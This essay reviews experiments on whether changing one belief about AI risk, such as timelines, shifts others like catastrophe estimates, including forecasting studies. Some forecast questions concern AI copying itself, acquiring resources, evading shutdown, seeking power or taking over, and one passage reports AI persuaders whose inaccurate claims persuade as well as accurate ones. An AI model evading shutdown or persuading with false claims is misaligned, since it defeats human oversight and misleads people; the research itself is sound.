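Averaging over all the other topics can hide a change in the few closest to the target. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, looked for such changes in two experiments with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans. They used a first survey to estimate a network of the sample's attitudes, and registered in advance which attitudes should change and by how much. In a second survey, they tried to change attitudes to banking and terrorism in the first experiment, and to banking and crime in the second. The target attitudes changed, and so did others. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more.

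The changes were small. Brandt, in his interview with Grossmann for the Niskanen Center, called them secondary effects of persuasion, which is itself rarely strong. These small changes could be consistent with Coppock and Green's results, because a small effect on neighbouring attitudes would almost disappear in an average that also included distant ones.

However, the message is also more likely to directly affect attitudes that are closer to the target attitude in the network. A text about terrorism may contain reasons to support police surveillance, whatever the reader concludes about terrorism. The change would then fade with distance in the network even if nobody inferred one attitude from another. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found in a mediation analysis that changes in the target attitude statistically accounted for changes in the others, but a direct effect of the message on both could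 produce the same result.

Coppock and Green mention one field experiment as an exception to the usual pattern. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied canvassers in South Florida who talked with voters for about ten minutes and encouraged them to take the perspective of others. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Attitudes improved by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale for how warmly people feel towards a group, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says*. Opinions on gay rights also changed, although the conversations were about transgender rights.

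The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations. A voter might have reasoned that if transgender people deserve legal protection, gay people do too. Or the conversation may have made her more sympathetic to anyone who faces prejudice, which would influence both opinions.

The same difficulty arises with the largest spillovers, which come from conversations with AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a conversation of about eight minutes. In the first of two studies, with 774 people, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic.

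These participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the discussion. Their average belief in the theories they hadn't discussed fell by 3.05 points, while in the control group it rose by 1.64. The 4.7-point difference is more than a quarter of the effect on the theory they discussed, though about a third of it comes from the unexplained rise in the control group. Among theories that participants initially believed, belief fell by 9.4 points, against 3.3 in the control group. Regression to the mean probably explains some of both falls, since the calculation includes only ratings that began high. Two months later, the groups still differed by 5.3 points.

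Participants who lost the argument about one conspiracy theory may have inferred that they had reason to doubt others. For example, if a website misled them about the Moon landings, they have a reason to distrust what it wrote about vaccines. Alternatively, the model may have made them less receptive to conspiracy theories in general by encouraging critical thinking and offering ordinary explanations for suspicious events. In that case, a shared disposition would explain why the beliefs were correlated, and the conversation would have changed that disposition.

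Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, doubts that the conversation had such a deep effect. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, he argues that the psychological longings behind such beliefs remain afterward, and notes that most participants still believed their theory. The lasting drop in belief in other conspiracy theories is some evidence against his view, but it was only about 3 points, which leaves most of any disposition to believe such theories in place.

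A follow-up makes another explanation less likely, namely that people change their minds because they defer to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. The conversations reduced belief about equally in both groups. The researchers measured only the belief under discussion, so their results don't show whether deference affects spillover to other beliefs.

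### Pointing out the connection, and asking people for their reasons

Turgut Keskintürk turned the idea that people fail to think of related beliefs into a simple model in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*. A person holds two related beliefs, ρᵢ and ρⱼ, and has just changed the first. She looks for the inconsistency and removes it only if:

λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)² > ck

Here λ is how much inconsistency bothers her, k is the effort of searching her memory, and c is the share of this effort that remains after a reminder. Suppose λ is 1, the beliefs are 0.3 apart and the search effort is 0.20. Her discomfort from the inconsistency is only 0.09, less than the effort of searching, so she leaves it alone. A reminder that reduces the effort to 0.08 makes the revision worthwhile.

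In his experiment with 2,414 Americans, the facts came from the two inequality graphs and an animation about social mobility. The reminder was that, according to some experts, income inequality may be linked to differences in social mobility. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports that the facts alone strongly affected beliefs about their own subject but left the other beliefs unchanged. With the reminder, the other beliefs moved in the expected direction, but the estimates were imprecise and not statistically significant.

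The reminder also left unclear whether more inequality goes with more mobility or less, so readers who accepted it might not have known which way to revise their beliefs. When Keskintürk later showed participants their answers about inequality and mobility, most called them consistent. They may have seen no inconsistency to resolve, in which case lowering what his model calls the search cost would make no difference.

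In a later version of *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, he also writes that he knows at least a dozen people who have looked for dynamic constraint. He says their results were usually mixed or negative, and that almost all of them left the results unpublished. If he is right, the published experiments make spillover look more common than it is. He nearly left his own experiment unpublished too, until comments from colleagues persuaded him to write it up.

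In most of these experiments, the researchers decide which beliefs ought to be connected. The preprint *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports two online experiments in which participants made that choice. Each participant described a deeply held attitude and a belief central to it. A language model then wrote a factual argument against that belief, an argument against another relevant belief the participant hadn't mentioned, or a placebo text. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects lasted at least a week. But the argument against the belief participants named changed their attitude more, and for longer.

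This experiment comes closest of the political ones to testing a crux. If Tom says he dismisses catastrophe mainly because people can always switch AI off, but he only uses this to defend a view he got elsewhere, refuting it should change his catastrophe estimate no more than refuting another relevant belief would. The preprint's result suggests that people rely, at least partly, on the reasons they give. However, an argument written to attack someone's main reason may also contain points against the attitude itself. The preprint also had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in June 2025.

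### Learning what goes with what

If changing one opinion has so little effect on the others, it is puzzling that elites hold such consistent opinions. Coppock and Green suspect that pressure from other people keeps elites' opinions consistent. When a member of Congress departs from the party's position on an issue, colleagues, interest groups and journalists soon criticize them.

Coppock and Green tested a mild version of this pressure on the participants in their second study. According to *Errata*, 30% of the original sample and 24% of the repeat sample, both from Lucid, preferred a smaller government with fewer services but wanted more spending on education, or the reverse. Coppock and Green pointed out the contradiction to a random half of these people and asked about education again. Both halves then gave their views on five other kinds of spending, scored from −1 (cut all five) to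 +1 (increase all five). Among those who preferred small government, pointing out the contradiction lowered the average score by 0.17 in the original sample and 0.15 in the repeat. Too few people had the opposite contradiction (26 and 111) to show a clear effect.

People can therefore make their opinions more consistent when someone points out a conflict between them. The participants may have reconsidered what small government requires, or wanted to avoid a second correction. Coppock and Green's explanation for the elites works in either case, since politicians hear such criticism all the time.

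Consistency may also come from knowing which opinions belong together. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) used several decades of surveys from the United States and Britain and found that people held stable views mainly when they knew which positions go together ideologically and also agreed with their party. Only about 20% to 40% of Americans held stable views on many policy issues.

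The second condition is the one that matters for package adoption. If people had worked out their opinions from principles, those who knew the usual combinations but disagreed with their party should have held their views as firmly as those who agreed with it. Their views were less stable, which suggests that many people keep an opinion because their party supplies and repeats it. But these are survey correlations, and people who agree with their party may differ from others in other ways that make their opinions stable.

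An experiment that Brandt described to the Niskanen Center gives more direct evidence. He and his colleagues asked Americans about a farm subsidy policy they knew little about. Some learned that Democrats liked it, some that Republicans did, and some learned neither party's view. Participants followed their own party, and they came to see the policy as connected to their party and to almost every other attitude in the study. They had read no argument linking farm subsidies to abortion or taxes, so the links came from the party label.

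A voter can sensibly infer her opinion on farm policy from her party's position if its leaders share her values and know more about farming. But this gives her no reason to revise one policy opinion when she changes another, which would explain why the elites in Coppock and Green's study had correlated opinions, yet an op-ed that changed one didn't change the others.

Brandt's survey data fit this account too. When he averaged people's answers over ten years, the correlations between attitudes were very similar to those in a single survey. He concluded that such correlations mostly reflect stable divisions between groups of people.

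### From policies to probabilities

Beliefs about AI risk constrain one another logically more than most of these opinions do. People can oppose railway subsidies and support public health care for veterans without contradicting themselves, because they can value the two differently. But someone who thinks an early arrival of AI makes catastrophe more likely can't consistently shorten her timeline and change nothing else. Since Wyer's students followed the laws of probability quite closely, we should expect more spillover between AI risk beliefs than between policy opinions, at least among people who think in probabilities.

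The political experiments gave little evidence that people infer one factual belief from another, so it is hard to say how much they do. Whether inequality has risen and how easily people move up the economic ladder are both factual questions, but learning about one hardly changed beliefs about the other.

The op-ed experiment also gives an idea of how precise an AI experiment has to be. The 3-point spillover predicted earlier from a 20-point change in timelines is 0.15 / 0.67, or about 22%, of the effect on the target when both are measured in standard deviations. Coppock and Green's pooled interval excludes a spillover of that size, but their elite interval doesn't. An equally precise experiment on AI experts could find a spillover near zero even if every expert reasoned exactly as probability theory requires.

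Package adoption may also work differently for AI beliefs. No political party tells its supporters when to expect advanced AI, and many people don't know what their own groups think about the subject. People who follow the debate closely do know, and the farm subsidy experiment could be adapted to test whether they take beliefs from their groups. Researchers could tell some participants that people worried about AI mostly expect future systems to run on optical chips, and tell others that sceptics expect this. The type of chip has almost no bearing on AI safety. If worried participants adopted the prediction when it came from their own side, and then rated it as connected to timelines and the off switch, they would have added it to the package without any argument for doing so.

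## What experiments on AI risk beliefs found

Researchers have run several persuasion experiments about AI risk, but most tried to make people more worried about AI in general rather than change one belief behind the worry. Field's survey of AI experts was one of the smallest of these experiments, but the only one that asked about timelines, AI's goals, switching AI off and catastrophe together.

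### Four readings for 111 experts

Field drew up nine statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 interviews, and asked 111 experts how far they agreed with each on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Experts who wanted AI that outperforms humans to be built soon also agreed more that we can always turn AI off, averaging 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

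The experts then read one of four short texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell sets out the problem of alignment
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario for the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which doesn't mention extinction and served as the baseline

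Afterwards they rated the nine statements again. They were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned, but Field concluded that the data were too weak to show an effect of the readings.

An experiment can test whether changing one belief changes another only if it changes the first belief. If a reading doesn't change anyone's timeline, experts who base their estimates of catastrophe on their timelines have no more reason to revise those estimates than experts whose temperament shaped both beliefs.

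Field goes further and argues that the experts' resistance to such different texts supports the existence of "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews". The sample was too small to support that conclusion, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. Even if their first and second answers correlated at 0.8, a comparison of one reading with the baseline would have 80% power only for effects of at least 0.51 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points on the question of whether people overstate the risks. The largest average effect of Coppock and Green's op-eds was 0.42 standard deviations. Combining the three warnings into one group lowers the detectable effect to about 0.41, but an effect of 0.22, the size of the op-eds' effect on political elites, would still go undetected about two times in three.

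Some experts may also have had good reasons not to change their minds. One complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph", and rejecting an argument that seems bad is not a sign of a rigid worldview. Even if the experts were stubborn, that wouldn't show that their beliefs are coherent, since people can be stubborn about unrelated opinions.

A larger sample alone wouldn't have separated the explanations, because some readings targeted more than one belief. *Situational Awareness*, for example, argues both that powerful AI is close and that it is dangerous.

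### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, enough to detect small effects. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

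The target belief was that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and the other beliefs concerned present harms. The existential-risk headlines had these effects:

| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P-value, adjusted for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
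| AI could cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Concern about present harms therefore rose on one measure in the first experiment and otherwise showed no clear change. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's 95% confidence intervals, estimated from its unadjusted p-values, exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales. If reading five extinction headlines does distract people, the effect is very small.

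The rise in the first experiment looks like a large spillover, at 64% of the effect on the target belief. The corresponding figure for the smaller, less certain rise on the same scale in the third experiment is 48%, while the op-eds had a spillover of about zero. People may have reasoned that a technology capable of wiping out humanity could certainly spread misinformation. Or the headlines may have made them uneasy about AI in general, which would raise their answers to any question about its dangers. A placebo text could have helped separate these explanations, but the control group read nothing. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about the two separately in the later experiments.

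Neither of these beliefs is a crux. The headlines argued for the conclusion, and nobody asked readers whether they then expected AI sooner or trusted the off switch less. Adding those questions would let the same design test for backward inference, but it would also need different headlines, because stories about existential risk usually describe AI escaping human control, which gives readers a direct reason to doubt the off switch.

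### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a change in the catastrophe estimate that looks much larger. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin of the Harvard physics department then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. They matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

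The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees chose from a set of ranges and the study used the midpoint of each, so the median could only move in large steps. Of the 89 attendees, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

We can't say how much of this the arguments caused, because there was no control group. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.

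People who said they had known only a little about the subject changed most. Nine of these 15 moved up and none moved down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up. We would expect this if people who know the debate well repeat an estimate they already have, as Ines might. However, the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people Soares had just convinced might have decided they had known very little before.

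Changes in the estimate also correlated at 0.29 with changes in confidence, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.47. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people really changed their minds, but people who wanted to please the speaker could also have raised both answers. Either way, people couldn't have inferred the estimate from their confidence in it. The event covered many cruxes, including whether language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing, but the survey asked about none of them, so it can't be used to measure a first-stage effect on a crux or a spillover.

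### Single arguments and single dates

AI Impacts' informal study *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* did present the arguments separately. Each participant, all of them Americans, estimated the chance of catastrophe, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated it again. Some arguments were about AI as a second intelligent species, the speed of change or the opinions of experts. One was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

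In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. Excluding the control, the arguments raised estimates by about 1.3% on average. Much of the change was probably noise. The music argument was the third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round, where counterarguments appeared under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

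The argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it included experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5%. The average participant had started at 24%, and one reader suggested that people moved towards the experts' figure.

AI Impacts asked participants how compelling they found each argument, but not whether they now believed its premise. If Tom reads that AI will change the world too fast for anyone to respond, and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.5%, he may have rejected that claim, or accepted it but seen no connection with catastrophe.

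The experiment that comes closest to changing only people's AI timelines is about jobs. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of the 2,440 American adults in their study that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about losing jobs or support for policies such as a universal basic income. Taken together, the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not affect policy preferences.

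Comparing the three dates is a good way to meet the exclusion condition because all three groups read that AI could replace workers in many professions, so that part of the message can't explain a difference between them. But UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the dates did not meaningfully change the target belief, which was when participants expected job losses to occur. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, possibly because it was the most believable. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when mass automation by 2026 would have been less than three years away. As in Field's survey, the target belief changed too little to show whether other beliefs would change with it.

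The June 2026 registration of *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* describes a survey experiment that randomly assigns videos and information about capital, then measures expectations about jobs and incomes and views on regulation and redistribution. The experiment could show whether several beliefs about AI change together, but catastrophe isn't among its main outcomes.

Other studies look at which messages would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Of six themes, jobs did best and existential risk did worst. Participants may still have believed the messages about existential risk, since someone can accept that AI might end humanity and find a message about her children more compelling. The study didn't measure whether any message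 changed a belief, so it has no estimate of a first-stage effect either.

### Stronger persuasion from AI

Some of these experiments may have failed to change the target belief because a few paragraphs are a weak treatment. Conversations with AI are much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade participants to support policies in Britain, in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

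Suppose such a conversation could raise people's belief in short timelines by 14 points. If they think catastrophe is 15 points more likely when timelines are short, as in the earlier example, their estimates of catastrophe should rise by about 2.1 points. Under the same assumptions as before, including a correlation of 0.8 with the first survey, a study would need about 520 people per group to detect that increase. Hackenburg and colleagues had 6,923 participants across their experiments, so a study of this size is practical.

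Beliefs about timelines might not move as far as opinions on British policies did. But the conversations about conspiracy theories, which also concerned matters of fact, reduced belief by even more, and Menon and Zhang's participants read only a short text.

A bigger problem is that the AI systems persuade by making many checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. A system that makes 37 claims while arguing about timelines may well include a few about careless companies or unreliable safety tests, which would break the exclusion condition. Participants can also change the subject by asking whether AI will kill everyone.

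Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI that had to keep its messages as short as the debaters' and write them as slowly. It made about 12 claims per conversation, a third as many as the AI without these limits. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller, matching that of debaters who had received extra coaching (9.7 points). An experiment on timelines would need about 1,070 people per group to detect an effect of 9.7 points, roughly twice as many as for the unrestricted AI's effect. The larger sample may be worthwhile because conversations with fewer claims are easier to keep to one subject.

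Excluding the conversations that strayed from timelines would undo the random assignment, because people who ask about extinction probably differ from those who don't, and they would be removed from only one group. It would be safer to instruct the AI to decline questions about anything except timelines, keep everyone in the analysis, and have independent raters check how often the AI still discussed other topics.

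The effect of the AI conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. At that point the predicted spillover would be 0.3 points, and detecting it would take nearly 28,000 people per group, even if the first survey predicted the final answers as well as it did over a shorter gap. An experiment with AI conversations should therefore look for spillover within days or weeks, though it could miss beliefs that people revise more slowly.

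### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changed one AI risk crux and then measured the catastrophe estimate and the other cruxes in the same people. Each existing study lacks at least one part of it:

| Study | Random assignment | Change in a crux | Change in belief about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Yes | None clear | None clear |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Not measured | Rose |
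| Harvard event | No | Not measured | Rose |
| AI Impacts | Yes | Not measured | Rose slightly |
| Menon and Zhang | Yes | Little change in expected dates | Not measured |

We therefore can't tell from these studies whether Ines inferred her 40% from her timeline. They do show that direct arguments for the risk of catastrophe can change people's beliefs about it, which is consistent with all five explanations.

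Most of what the missing experiment needs already exists. Researchers could ask about the cruxes in Field's survey as probabilities and replace his readings with an AI conversation limited to timelines. They should also check whether the conversation changes a disposition. In the first three studies of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants completed a general scale of conspiracist beliefs before and after talking to an AI about one conspiracy theory. An experiment on AI risk could use a scale of general pessimism, or of trust in long arguments, in the same way.

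## Asking people for conditional forecasts

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can use conditional forecasts to ask people how much a crux matters to them. A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event if another happens. Suppose Ines puts the chance that AI outperforms the best human scientists by 2030 at 70%, and says that catastrophe is 50% likely if it does and 15% likely if it doesn't. The 35-point gap between the two conditional forecasts measures how strongly she claims to infer her belief about catastrophe from her timeline.

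Researchers can also check whether her answers are consistent. Weighting the two conditional forecasts by her timeline gives 0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 15% = 39.5%, close to her stated 40%. If she had said 25% instead of 50%, the total would be 22%, and she would presumably have reached her 40% some other way. A match is weaker evidence of how she reached it, because she may have chosen the conditional forecasts to fit a number she already had.

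Unlike a correlation, which describes a sample, a conditional forecast describes one person's reasoning.

### What an answer is worth

The gap between the conditional forecasts doesn't show how much someone expects to learn, since she may already be almost sure whether the event will happen. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore use a measure called value of information (VOI), which is how much knowing the answer to a question would change a person's belief on average. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, this formula reproduces their worked example:

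VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + [1 − P(C)] × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

D measures how far the new estimate q is from the old estimate p, and is zero if they are equal. The logarithms (to base 10) give more weight to changes in small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

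In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. D is 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, so the value of the question is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. That is about 2% of the 0.217 she would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

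The data the Forecasting Research Institute released with the study include a forecaster called Eve, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but her estimate of catastrophe would still be 3% if one did. The question therefore has a value of zero for her. If Eve reports her reasoning correctly, changing her mind about cyberattacks would not change her catastrophe estimate.

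### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended most of the concerned participants.

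Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants debated online and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, in which each summarised the other's view and both looked for cruxes. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. All but one concerned events by 2030.

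The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the political response to AI that spring, not to anything a sceptic had told them.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the lack of agreement, because in a survey at the end each side could summarise the other's main arguments well. But the lack of agreement doesn't show that the participants' views came from temperament either, because they mostly exchanged arguments about existing evidence, and people who have already weighed that evidence may have little reason to change their minds.

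This outcome also isn't unusual for such projects. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters barely influenced each other in an earlier tournament, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on scientific questions, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

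### Different questions mattered to each side

The table gives each group's median forecasts for five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
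| Median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| US government requires testing before AI is deployed | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 80% | 21% / 21% |

The concerned group's most valuable questions were mainly about alignment, including whether researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution. The sceptics' most valuable questions were about technologies that could kill everyone and about AI seeking power in practice, for example by swinging an election. Many sceptics had argued that killing every human would be very hard, so it makes sense that progress in lethal technology would matter to them.

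The concerned group thought a law requiring testing was far more likely than the sceptics did, but the question about it had no value of information for the median person in either group. In a survey of these 22 people, expecting the law would therefore go with a high catastrophe estimate, even though few of them would infer one from the other. Some of those zero values may come from two inferences that cancel, however, since testing could make AI safer but a law requiring it might also be a sign that AI had become alarming.

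The sceptics' small changes aren't evidence of stubbornness. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because the probability-weighted average of her future estimates would then be higher than her current one. If testers found the dangerous abilities in the first row, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold.

Rosenberg and colleagues identified the most valuable question for each person. The median value of these questions was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. For someone who starts at 25%, a value of 5.3% could mean a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to about 6%, and an estimate of about 30% if it didn't happen. Some people therefore claim to make large inferences. But choosing each person's highest value from as many as 37 questions also selects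 forecasts in which error happened to exaggerate the value.

### How much of the disagreement a crux would remove

A question can be valuable to both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they learned the answer:

VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer

It is negative if they would disagree more. The strongest question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find the abilities in the table's first row. Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned) had the median result among the 121 possible pairs, measured as a share of their disagreement:

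| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The institute combines these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected difference is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a reduction of 5.35%, calculated on a log scale, but it is about 4.6% when calculated from the percentage points.

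If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael's estimate would rise much further than Blake's. They are still expected to converge, because both think testers probably won't find them, and that result would lower Yael's estimate toward Blake's.

Very little of Blake and Yael's disagreement comes from the crux itself. If Blake accepted Yael's 31.5% but kept his conditional forecasts, his estimate would rise only from 0.200% to 0.204%. Likewise, if Yael accepted Blake's 15%, hers would fall from 22.9% to 21.1%. The rest of the disagreement is in their conditional forecasts, which depend on everything else they believe about AI. The institute is exploring a similar calculation, which it calls "counterpart credences".

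Results for other pairs varied widely. The same question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic who forecast 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant who forecast 30%. Participants never gave forecasts that assumed several events at once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gap a combination of cruxes would close. Ten cruxes that would each close 5% of the gap might together close half of it if they were unrelated, but barely more than 5% if they all reflected the same underlying question.

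### When people like you change their minds

For each group, the most valuable question about events by 2030 was whether people who thought like its members would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if alignment researchers changed their minds. That question had no value for the median sceptic, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their estimates at all. Alignment researchers would probably not change their minds, which would leave concerned participants slightly more worried and most sceptics where they were, so the answer would be expected to move the groups further apart.

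We would expect this from package adoption. But Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Someone who thinks for herself could sensibly answer the same way.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could also ask participants how they would change their own estimates if their peers reread the same arguments and halved theirs, with no new evidence about AI. Someone who would still halve her estimate is relying on her peers' judgement. That can be reasonable if her peers are better at assessing the arguments, but she would not be inferring her estimate from a crux about AI.

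### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median member of the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar odds, 30% and 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

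Their timelines differed most on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, while three of the 11 sceptics said never. Some sceptics thought that AI would lack physical abilities for a long time, or that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely.

This suggests that an important source of the disagreement is when people expect AI to take over. Most surveys instead ask when AI will outperform humans at most work, and two people can agree on that date while differing by four centuries on when AI will take over. The study's conditional questions can't show how much the sceptics would change their views if they expected AI to take over by 2045.

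The one conditional question that went beyond 2030 asked about economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070, which would probably require very capable AI. It was the concerned group's most valuable question. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw the growth as a sign of dangerous AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI. If people draw opposite conclusions about catastrophe from AI progress, a persuasion experiment could find an average spillover of zero even though most participants had changed their estimates.

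### A worldview, or a view about AI?

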